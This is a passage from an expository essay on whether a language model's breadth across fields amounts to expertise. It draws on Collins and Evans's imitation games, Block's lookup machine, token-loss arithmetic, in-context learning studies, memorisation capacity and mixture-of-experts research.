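On the opposing view, range is only a large number of ordinary skills, like the knowledge in a library or a university. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) suggest that knowing everything "may be an overrated attribute" in a single model. They propose instead a society of small specialist models, which they compare to a team of human experts. To evaluate a new drug, a coordinating model would split up the question, send the parts to a legal model and a biochemistry model, and combine the answers. If such a society could match a large general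 model in every field, developers could produce range by adding specialists. This is only a proposal, though, and the combined answers may not be as good as those of one model that knows both fields.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that spreads finite resources over many tasks will tend to do worse at each than a system that concentrates on one. They therefore doubt that an AI for folding both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that an ideal predictor never has to get worse at law to get better at chemistry, because that proof was for a predictor with unlimited capacity. They also acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common.

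They allow one exception, for models that send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. They think such a model performs best through internal specialisation, even though it may seem general. If so, the model is something like a team inside one machine, which supports the idea that range is a quantity. But it can still avoid some of the delays of a human team, such as finding a colleague and waiting for a reply.

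The two sides disagree more about whether time and coordination should count than about what a model can do. On a question within one field, the right specialist can do better than a model with the scores in the table. The model's range becomes an advantage when a job crosses several fields and has to be finished within hours.

### Polymaths, universities, search engines and a lookup machine

A polymath who scored 80 in chemistry, law and poetry would equal the model in the table. The model would then no longer pass the single-person standard, even though it hadn't changed, so this standard partly measures which people happen to exist.

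Most of us would be more impressed by this polymath than by three people who each scored 80 in one field. Some of that admiration is for the ability to learn, though it also seems to suggest that range is itself an ability. Anyone who masters three professions in one lifetime must learn quickly, and would probably be good at a fourth. A model's range isn't the same kind of evidence of quick learning, because the model may have read far more about each field than any student has time for. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure an AI system by how fast it acquires new skills, and on that measure having many skills already counts for little.

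A university has experts in more fields than any one person could master, so it passes the single-person standard if that standard can apply to institutions. Few people would call it a superhuman mind. It is usually about as good at chemistry as its best chemists, and when a student asks a question, one lecturer answers it. Grace makes a similar observation about the American retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum, an employee can react as quickly as any other person, but the organisation as a whole did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures. A model differs from a university in this respect if it can use several fields within a single answer.

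A search engine gives access to even more subjects, but the reader still has to understand the results. A model that uses a search engine is harder to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of search a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. Search makes up for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, and it hides the model's lack of lasting memory of its own experience. A test of the model's own range should therefore exclude search.

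People use search engines too, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in such comparisons should have tools. If a search engine raised each specialist's score outside their own field from 20 to 50, their averages would rise from 43 to 63, and the model's lead would fall from 37 points to 17.

The most extreme case is an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that start with all the lines so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence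 in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

If chemists, lawyers and poets had written the replies stored in Block's machine, it would have the range of all of them and would pass the single-person standard without thinking. It could not pass the team standard, because the people who wrote the replies could give the same ones themselves, with enough time.

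Not everyone accepts Block's conclusion that intelligence depends on a system's inner processes. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should focus on what a system can do, not how it does it. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, are closer to Block. They warn that if intelligence required only complex enough functions, a vast database or an elaborate lookup table could qualify. They say real intelligence also requires creating new concepts, reconciling conflicting ideas by giving reasons, and keeping a consistent identity over time. They think current language models do none of this, but they support the claim with philosophical argument, not experiments.

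Language models can't work the way Block's machine does. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful options for each. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. But a real model learns from trillions of tokens (more than 10¹²), so it can't have a stored reply for most of what people might ask.

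Block also says that if engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents. A trained model is more like that machine than like the lookup machine, since nobody wrote its replies in advance. But it may still answer a common chemistry question with a sentence from a textbook, in which case the credit belongs to the textbook's author. A model that mostly repeats what it has read could therefore score high on a test of common questions from fifty fields.

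### Who can check the work

These distinctions matter to anyone who has to check a model's output. If a model passes only the single-person standard, as the one in the table does, every field has a specialist who is better than the model and can find its mistakes. But no one person can judge everything the model does, so its users need access to many specialists and the money to pay them.

If the model also passes the best-specialist standard in some field, nobody can do that field's work as well as it can. People may still be able to check its results, because checking is often easier than doing. A mathematician can follow a proof she could not have found. But in fields where results are hard to verify, such as long-term medical advice, even the best specialist might not notice a subtle error.

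Work that combines fields is harder to check, even for a team. Suppose a model tells a drug company that its new molecule doesn't infringe a competitor's patent, because the two molecules differ in structure. A chemist confirms that the structures differ, and a lawyer confirms that the model has described the law correctly. The advice could still be wrong, because a difference that matters to a chemist may be too small to matter in court. To catch the mistake, the chemist and the lawyer have to discuss that exact point, or the company has to find someone who knows both subjects. Fifty fields make 1,225 pairs, and many will have few experts or none. If other experts are like inventors, the trend Jones found towards narrower specialities will make such people harder to find.

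## Whether predicting experts' words takes their expertise

The second premise of the breadth argument is that predicting an expert's text as well as possible takes the expert's knowledge. But only a small part of the text depends on that knowledge. Most of a chemistry paper is ordinary English, punctuation and terms the author has already used, and anyone who reads a lot of papers could guess these about as well as a chemist.

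### How much expertise lowers the loss

Suppose a technical passage has 1,000 tokens, and predicting 50 of them well requires knowledge of the subject. Any reader has a loss of 2 bits on each of the other 950. On each of those 50, a layman gives the right token a probability of 1/50, for a loss of 5.64 bits, and an expert gives it 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. The layman's total loss is 1,900 + 282 = 2,182 bits, and the expert's is 1,900 + 50 = 1,950 bits. The layman therefore averages about 2.18 bits per token, only 12% more than the expert's 1.95.

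If such passages make up a millionth of the corpus, expertise in the subject lowers the average loss across the corpus by about 0.0000002 bits per token, so training pushes a real model very weakly towards acquiring that expertise.

Someone who knows only how chemists talk can also get much of the benefit of expertise. Suppose a reader has noticed which compounds chemists tend to mention together, and gives the right token a probability of 1/10 without knowing why it is right. The reader's loss on each of the 50 tokens is then 3.32 bits, exactly halfway between the layman's and the expert's, so in this example knowing how chemists talk provides half the benefit of expertise.

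### Fluency without practice

A chemist knows what other chemists say, can judge whether it is right, and can do chemistry. People usually learn these together, but someone can have one without the others. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language. Practitioners normally have both, but a specialist journalist or a sports coach who never played may have only the fluency.

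The idea came out of an argument about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that a machine couldn't be intelligent without a body. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but, according to Oliver Sacks, spoke completely fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body. He thought a group needs its practices to develop its language, but that one member can learn the language just by talking with the others. He still didn't think computers could be intelligent, because they couldn't grow up in a society.

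Collins and Evans also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis" that someone who has learned only a field's language can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test involving only language. Log loss is such a test, so if the hypothesis is true, a model could predict surgeons' words as well as a surgeon could and still be unable to operate. Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture that may be wrong. It is also hard to test, because researchers have to find people who had every chance to learn a field's language but no chance to learn its practice.

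### The imitation games

To measure interactional expertise, Collins and Evans used a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge exchanges text messages with a member of a certain group and someone pretending to be a member, and tries to tell which is which. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, describe how this worked for blindness. In some rounds a blind judge questioned a blind person and a sighted pretender, and in others a sighted judge questioned a sighted person and a blind pretender. The blind pretenders were more successful, probably because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people seldom talk with anyone who is blind.

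The Cardiff group found the same pattern with colour and music. According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not convincingly pretend to have it. Few people have spent much time talking with someone who has perfect pitch.

Arsal and colleagues criticize the blindness study for treating results as independent when some people had played several roles. In their own version, blind and sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. New judges then assessed the descriptions one at a time. Like the earlier study, this one found evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge (knowledge that is hard to put into words) by spending time with its members.

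Collins tested himself as well. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, but he says he "could not do a calculation". *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a specialist. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

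In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, he tried again with eight new questions. This time other people answered too, and different groups marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from specialists | Marks from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
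| Three physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The groups were small and Collins ran the test himself, but he did much better than the physicists from neighbouring fields, who knew far more physics in general. He had learned to talk like a specialist without learning to do the work. The social scientists who marked the answers could hardly tell the groups apart, so a reader without the expertise is a poor judge of whether a model has it.

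### Predicting the next reply

Collins once set his readers something very close to a prediction task. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. Collins thought the team should do more research on noise with its 40-metre prototype before building detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish answered that the noise in the prototype was already low enough, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. In his annotated transcript, Collins stops here and challenges readers to work out what he said next. He says that anyone who can't think of his reply or an equally good one has less interactional expertise than he does.

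Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, which the larger detectors would need to get enough light. Barish said no. Collins then suggested that power recycling might bring new kinds of noise. Barish accepted this, but said it would be "technical noise", which takes hard work to remove but doesn't threaten the basic design.

A reader who knew only what physicists sound like would have had little chance of predicting that question. Predicting it requires knowing how the two instruments differ and which difference matters to Barish's argument, but it doesn't require a calculation. This suggests that predicting experts' words can require a good deal of understanding, but less than the experts have.

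Mathematics is the obvious exception. In Collins's first game, the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove signs of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, objects that a mathematical problem would immediately expose the sociologist. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists don't need mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to his work. Whoever is right about physicists, a language model has to predict the equations in its corpus too, and knowing how experts talk won't be enough for that.

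### Telling good science from bad

Knowing what experts say is also different from knowing whether they are right. Collins learned this when he was asked why engineers might build a future detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air, and that the specialists had all answered wrongly. He later found that he was ten years out of date, because physicists now worried more about the effect of tiny ripples in the ground. Both explanations are in the literature. A good predictor has to expect the older one in a paper from 2000 and the newer one in a paper from 2011, but it can use the dates to do this without knowing why physicists changed their minds.

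*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes an example from the edge of science that raises a similar problem. Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard method of detection. One of them called it professionally done, but they all chose not to study it further. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that they recognised a type of attack on relativity that physicists had long since stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking with other physicists, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

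They acknowledge that a model might find similar criteria in written text. This seems likely, at least in part, because physicists' decisions to ignore a paper affect what they later write and cite. But a model best predicts the fringe paper itself, like the weak school essay on acids, by following the author, whether the author is right or wrong.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The early history of the TEA laser, a type of gas laser, is a good example. The laser's top electrode had to be connected to a heavy capacitor. Scientists who worked only from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Others copied a group with a working laser and mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short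 enough, but people could copy the arrangement without knowing that the lead's length mattered. Physicists only later explained that it mattered because of the lead's inductance. Even someone who had built one of these lasers could struggle to build another. Cardiff University lists a 1975 paper about Bob Harrison, who had enormous difficulty with his second laser although his first was working across the room.

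Collins (2001) calls this unrecognised knowledge, because a visitor can pick up a habit in someone else's laboratory without visitor or host realising that it is important. Some other kinds of knowledge go unwritten for simpler reasons. Scientists may keep tricks of the trade to themselves, a journal may not have room for them, and some things are easier to show than to describe.

A text predictor doesn't need knowledge that has no effect on what anyone writes, and it can't learn such knowledge from text. The premise can therefore be true of the knowledge that affects experts' words without being true of all their expertise. But a skill that nobody has described may still affect what people write. If one laboratory reports repeated success with its lasers and another reports only failures, the reports contain evidence of a difference that neither laboratory has noticed.

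A model can learn something from such evidence. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used tutoring conversations in which children in first to fifth grade made mistakes in mathematics. They gave the language model GPT-4o examples with replies from novice and expert tutors and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then showed these steps to people who had never tutored mathematics and asked them to reply to five mistakes. Other participants got guidance that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and some got no guidance. Each group had 85 to 99 people.

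The guidance that GPT-4o drew from the experts' replies brought the novices closer to expert level than the guidance from the interviews did. The experts showed more in their replies than they managed to explain in the interviews. GPT-4o also scored the replies, though Cho and colleagues compared its scores with ratings from experienced tutors. Their experiment measured the quality of written replies, not how much children learned. Tutoring also consists largely of talking, so there is less reason to expect the same result for laser building.

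### A derivation and a surgeon's memoir

Mathematics and surgery are close to opposite extremes in how much of an expert's skill is needed to predict their words. Suppose a text says that *y* = *x*³ sin *x* and then begins to write the derivative. The next line is 3*x*² sin *x* + *x*³ cos *x*. Someone who had seen a lot of calculus without understanding it might expect powers of *x*, a sine and a cosine, but would have trouble combining them correctly. To predict the line reliably for any function, a model needs a method that gives the right answer. Predicting the words here is nearly the same task as doing the work, because everything the mathematician used is on the page.

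A surgeon's memoir leaves out much of the skill the surgeon used. A 1996 paper on Cardiff University's list describes a veterinary surgeon who couldn't find the uterus he was trying to remove from a ferret. He searched six times, then closed the wound. He could advise others to search about half a dozen times before giving up, and a model that had read this advice could predict "six" in a similar story, but that wouldn't enable it to recognise the organ by touch. Readers of a memoir don't have the surgeon's sense of touch either, so lacking it doesn't put the model at a disadvantage in prediction.

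But talk can convey more about sensory experience than we might expect. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. The blind participants had a rich understanding of colour, well beyond facts such as bananas being yellow, although they still couldn't have sorted unlabelled paint samples by colour. The researchers concluded that the blind participants had developed this understanding through language alone.

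The expertise needed to predict a text therefore varies from passage to passage within a field. When a surgical case report lists the patient's symptoms, scans and blood tests before the diagnosis, predicting the diagnosis takes much of the reasoning that a doctor would do from the same evidence. But a model can predict the same surgeon's description of tying a knot inside the abdomen without being able to tie one. Mathematical writing also has passages that are easy to predict, such as a paper's acknowledgements or a standard proof that hundreds of textbooks print in the same form.

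It can be hard to tell whether a model has worked out the answer to a standard problem or remembered it. Collins and Thorne discuss a modified version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between three doors. ChatGPT failed on the modified version in 2023, but language models were succeeding a year or so later. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had written about the new version in the meantime or developers had corrected the models by hand, though better training could also explain it. When they invented another version, the models again gave very different answers from people. Such trick questions show that a familiar text can mislead a model, but not that it can never reason its way through a problem.

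### Sonnets and legal briefs

Style may seem to be an exception, because it involves no operation or experiment that the words leave out. A poem consists of its words, so a model that could predict a poet perfectly could also write that poet's kind of poem.

However, much of what makes a text sound right is quite easy to learn. In an English sonnet, the third line rhymes with the first. Suppose 200 words would make equally good sense at the end of the third line, but only four of them rhyme. Knowing the rhyme scheme raises the probability of the right word from 1/200 to 1/4, which saves 5.64 bits. A sonnet has seven line endings that must rhyme with an earlier one, so in a poem of 150 tokens the rule saves about 0.26 bits per token. That is slightly more than expertise saved in the technical passage at the start, and the same rule works for thousands of other sonnets.

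Predicting which of the four rhymes a particular poet chose is much harder, and can save at most another 2 bits on average. A model may therefore learn to write correct sonnets long before it learns much about anyone's taste. When it writes one, it will tend to use the words to which it assigns the highest probability, which a good poet would often avoid.

Prediction is also difficult because writers don't always compose in order. A poet can think of the final couplet first and then rewrite the opening to prepare for it, but the model has to predict the opening before seeing the couplet. The rap battle example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* relies on the same difference. To predict carefully revised writing very well, a model would have to anticipate what the writer planned to say later.

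A model can learn the conventions of legal briefs, such as numbered headings, respectful phrases and citations in a fixed format, from briefs on any subject. But when a brief cites a case after a sentence about when a landlord may enter a flat, these conventions don't determine which case it cites. Someone who knew only the style might invent a plausible name. To do better, a predictor has to know the cases and understand what the lawyer needs them to prove.

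Style can also reveal information that has little to do with expertise. A theoretical optical physicist who marked Collins's second test gave the specialists 25 points on average but Collins only 19, although the specialists had scored him almost as highly as they scored their colleagues. Collins found this puzzling and suspected the optical physicist had responded to style. If so, a reader can sometimes recognise an insider by their style without being able to judge the physics.

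In teaching, though, style is part of the skill. One child in the experiment by Cho and colleagues had answered 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. Without special guidance, GPT-4o explained each step and gave the correct answer, 56. A reply written with guidance also had the right arithmetic, but it left the child to work out 6 times 9 first and then add 2. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o had mainly learned from the experts how to communicate a response. Their checks suggested that it had learned more than how to copy the experts' wording.

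### Can anyone bluff through a long technical text?

One reply to all these doubts is that competence is hard to fake throughout a long technical text. A bluffer may get through a paragraph about quantum chemistry, but fifty pages of equations will contain hundreds of places where only someone who understands the subject could know what comes next.

The example of the 1,000-token passage supports this reply. The expert's advantage looked small when averaged over all the tokens, but it totalled 232 bits, so the expert gave the full passage a probability 2²³² (about 10⁷⁰) times as high as the layman did. A predictor that assigns probabilities to long technical texts as an expert does, including new texts it could not have memorised, must have learned a great deal that the layman lacks.

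But a predictor doesn't have to write those fifty pages. Even if it failed to foresee the author's last step, it can use that step to predict the next one. This is more like following a proof than finding one. Suppose a proof of 3,000 tokens depends on one inspired choice of a function, and failing to foresee that choice adds 15 bits to a predictor's total loss. That is only 0.005 bits per token, and the predictor can still predict the routine calculations that follow as well as anyone.

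Collins and Evans believe that reviewers of scientific papers rely on interactional expertise. A reviewer in Physics World would rather trust a physicist from another field than a sociologist who can pass the imitation game, and argues that doing physics teaches people about mathematics, instruments and data in ways that talking about it doesn't. Text can teach a model a good deal of that mathematics, because so much of the work is written down. But training rewards the model much less for predicting an inspired choice, even though a mathematician may have spent years on that one line.

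## How one model holds many fields and picks among them

A language model needs mathematical knowledge to predict a proof and medical knowledge to predict a case report. Nobody tells it which kind of text comes next, so it has to recognise the field from the words so far, and its weights have to hold the knowledge for every field.

### Working out who is writing

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the mixture that an ideal predictor matches as a sum over expert authors. The same sum works for kinds of author:

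*P*(token | text) = Σ *P*(kind | text) × *P*(token | kind, text)

The vertical bar means "given". For each kind of author, we multiply the probability that this kind is writing by the probability that such an author would write the token next. We then add up the results for all kinds.

Suppose chemists write 1% of a corpus, and the phrase "the residue was taken up in" is 500 times as common in their writing as in everyone else's. Before the phrase appears, the odds that the writer is a chemist are 1 to 99. The phrase multiplies those odds by 500, to 500 to 99, which is a probability of about 83%.

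Suppose a chemist would continue with "ethyl" 40% of the time and anyone else 0.1% of the time. A model that puts the probability that the author is a chemist at 83% would give "ethyl" a probability of 0.83 × 0.4 + 0.17 × 0.001, or about 33%. A model that kept the probability of a chemist at 1% would give "ethyl" only 0.5%, and its loss on that token would be 7.6 bits instead of 1.6.

If the next sentence contained another phrase that a chemist is 20 times more likely to write than another author, the odds would rise to 10,000 to 99, a probability of about 99%. But that ratio depends on the earlier text. Once a text has mentioned ethyl acetate, its author will probably mention it again, chemist or not, so the second mention is much weaker evidence than the first.

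The model also has to recognise the register. Someone who writes "so I dissolved the gunk in ethyl acetate" is probably a chemist too, but their next sentence is unlikely to sound like a journal article. So the kinds of author in the sum are narrower than professions, and include chemists writing papers, chemists chatting online and students writing up an experiment.

A model can produce these probabilities without having a separate predictor for each kind of author inside it.

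### Learning a task from a few examples

GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", it predicted "Polish" as the most likely next word. Researchers call this in-context learning. It was puzzling because nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and ordinary documents rarely look like such lists.

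*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model learns from examples in a prompt in much the same way as it recognises a kind of author. Each training document follows a hidden concept. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones, and it can infer a concept from the examples in a prompt in the same way. The formula above still applies, with concepts replacing kinds of author.

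They proved that this works when the model fits its training text perfectly and the evidence in each example outweighs the confusion from stringing unrelated examples together. Suppose each example is, on average, twice as likely under the right concept as under a rival. After ten examples, the rival's weight relative to the right concept has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the right concept soon dominates the sum.

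Xie and colleagues then generated artificial documents from a mixture of simple random processes, one for each concept. After training on these documents, two types of neural network could learn from examples in the prompt, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. This ability depended on the documents having hidden concepts. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory didn't explain.

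*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested whether trained models get the probabilities right. It used puzzles whose correct probabilities can be calculated, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for ordinary text. In one puzzle, a hidden rule pairs each number from 1 to 20 with a different partner. After seeing 12 pairs, an ideal predictor gives each of the 8 remaining partners a probability of 1/8. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules and the training data contained only 100,000, so a model could not have memorised them all. A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, still matched the ideal predictor's uncertainty to within about 0.001 bits. The error of a simpler network of similar size was orders of magnitude larger.

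But a model can make good predictions in more than one way. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on balls drawn from urns, each with its own proportions of colours. One strategy is to infer which of the training urns the balls probably came from. Another is to count the colours so far and predict from the counts, which also works for urns that weren't in the training data. With few training urns, the models behaved as if they were using the first strategy, and with many urns the second. For numbers in between, they started with the second and shifted to the first as training continued. A weighted average of the two strategies predicted their behaviour almost perfectly. If language models are similar, they may recognise common kinds of text from training but adapt to rare kinds as they process them.

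The strongest evidence against the Bayesian account comes from large models. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to predict the next one. The model could predict that result directly, or first invent results for several other patients. The invented results contain no new information, so over many repetitions the average prediction should be the same either way. Every Bayesian predictor has this property when the order of the patients doesn't matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three simple artificial tasks. The property held for short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. They concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

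So the formula can't describe those models exactly. It may still be a good approximation when a model recognises a field, because the text usually provides overwhelming evidence. After a page of organic chemistry, a model's odds could be off by a factor of ten and it would still assign a probability close to 1 to the writer being a chemist.

### What a label changes

Researchers can also look for signs of this recognition inside a model. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained small classifiers to identify a document's topic from 20 options, or its quality from three levels. The classifiers used a language model's internal activity after it had read up to 100 tokens of the document. They succeeded with an ordinary model, and they identified topics better when the model's training documents had come with labels for subject or quality. The information is therefore present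 in the model, but these results don't show that the model uses it to choose its next word.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They then asked a model with 1.6 billion weights a set of common-sense questions. It got 54.7% right with no website named, 60.9% when the questions followed the name of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% when they followed that of 4chan.org, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had the same weights each time, so the 7.3-point gap between the two sites came from the kind of source named before the questions. A test can therefore understate what a model knows if the questions look like text from a poor source.

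The website doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable website name for each of ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and the model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The average score of a model trained without labels rose by only 0.1 points, so most of its ability to recognise sources must depend on the text itself.

Labels can even weaken that ability. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, a 2025 study of artificial text, found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden kind of text from a short prompt. With a long prompt, they did about as well as models trained without labels. This is probably because a model that usually gets a label gets less practice using subtle clues.

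### How much knowledge fits in the weights

Recognising that an author is a chemist helps a model little if it lacks the capacity to store chemistry. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much models can store, using made-up biographies of as many as 20 million people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. With 300 possible universities, for example, storing which one a person attended takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. All five facts together take about 47 bits.

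They trained models on these biographies in varied wording, and used each model's accuracy to calculate how much information it must have stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes had stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one biography took up about 23 parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

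Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on meaningless text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every token contained 11 bits of information. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They measured the limit by increasing the number of sequences until the models stopped storing more.

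The two experiments counted different things. The biographies were worded in many ways, and only the facts counted, although the model also needed some of its weights for English sentences. The random sequences never changed, and every bit counted. This probably explains much of the gap, but the training methods differed too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. All of these figures measure how much a particular kind of training stored, so they don't set an upper limit on what the weights could hold.

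Even at the highest figure, a model's capacity is tiny compared with a real corpus. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. It can't store most of the text, so it has to rely on patterns that many texts share.

### What fields have in common

Morris and colleagues observed this change when they trained models on ordinary text. With a small training set, the models memorised individual passages. Once the set was too large to memorise, the models began to improve on text they had never seen. One theory the researchers mention is that a model with no spare capacity has to share information between passages to save space.

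Different fields have much in common. Chemists and lawyers both write in English, and both use arithmetic, dates and arguments from evidence. Some fields are more closely related, such as pharmacology and toxicology, which both need the structures of molecules. If *S* is the space needed for everything that *k* fields have in common and *F* is the space for what is special to each field, separate models need *k*(*S* + *F*) in total, while a single model needs only *S* + *kF* because it stores the shared part once.

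As an invented example, suppose *S* is 10 billion bits, *F* is 1 billion and there are fifty fields. The separate models need 550 billion bits and the single model needs 60 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 275 billion parameters against 30 billion. A developer with one good model can therefore add another field with little extra capacity. The fiftieth field adds 1 billion bits to the single model, whereas a separate model for it would need 11 billion.

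Sharing can't shrink *F*, though, and for some fields *F* consists largely of facts that can't be deduced from other facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) divides a model's parameters into those for language, procedures such as reasoning, and facts. Better training methods can fit the first two into less space. But nobody can deduce the year a particular museum opened, so a model has to store it.

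Li tested this division with obscure factual questions. Other researchers had found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halved about every three and a half months. If that were true of facts, scores on Li's questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So a model now needs far fewer parameters to have many skills, but not to store many facts. Goldfeder and colleagues' concern about spreading finite resources over many tasks therefore applies more to facts than to skills.

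### Do the parts of a network divide by subject?

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which seems made for holding separate fields. Some layers consist of many parallel modules, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Engineers call the modules "experts", which suggests one for chemistry, one for law and so on. Such a division would be the kind of internal specialisation that Goldfeder and colleagues had in mind.

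The first close studies found little sign of such a team. *Mixtral of Experts*, a 2024 paper on a model from the French company Mistral, compared which modules the router selected for different kinds of text. The selections were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Some of the clearest patterns were superficial. For instance, the spaces that indent lines of code always went to the same modules.

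One explanation is that modules do specialise, but in scattered small topics. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) broke the activity of two models down into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific. For each module, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. A module with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17 groups. The average was around 11 in both models, so the modules had some thematic unity but not much.

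Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons. One module can handle two topics without confusing them if they rarely occur together, so it may be better to combine chemistry with poetry than with pharmacology. Developers also usually train the router to keep all the modules equally busy, so when most of the text at one moment is about the same subject, it has to spread that subject over many modules.

*The Expert Strikes Back*, another study from 2026, describes modules by the small jobs they do. Modules in the early layers tend to put together parts of words, those in the middle layers handle grammar, and those in deeper layers retrieve knowledge of a subject. One module responds to citations in patents and legal cases, which is legal knowledge but only a small part of what a lawyer knows.

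Division by subject becomes clearer at a finer scale. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the individual neurons inside the modules of six models. For subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code, they picked out the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15–24%, still well above the roughly 6% expected by chance. Each subject thus has many neurons of its own and shares others. Its neurons sit in modules that also serve other subjects, although 13–23% of the modules held most of the neurons specific to one subject.

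Zhou and colleagues also found that the main neurons a model uses depend partly on the format of the text. Multiple-choice questions and free writing on similar content shared only about 35% of their main neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A model's knowledge of a field may therefore be partly tied to the format of the text it learned from.

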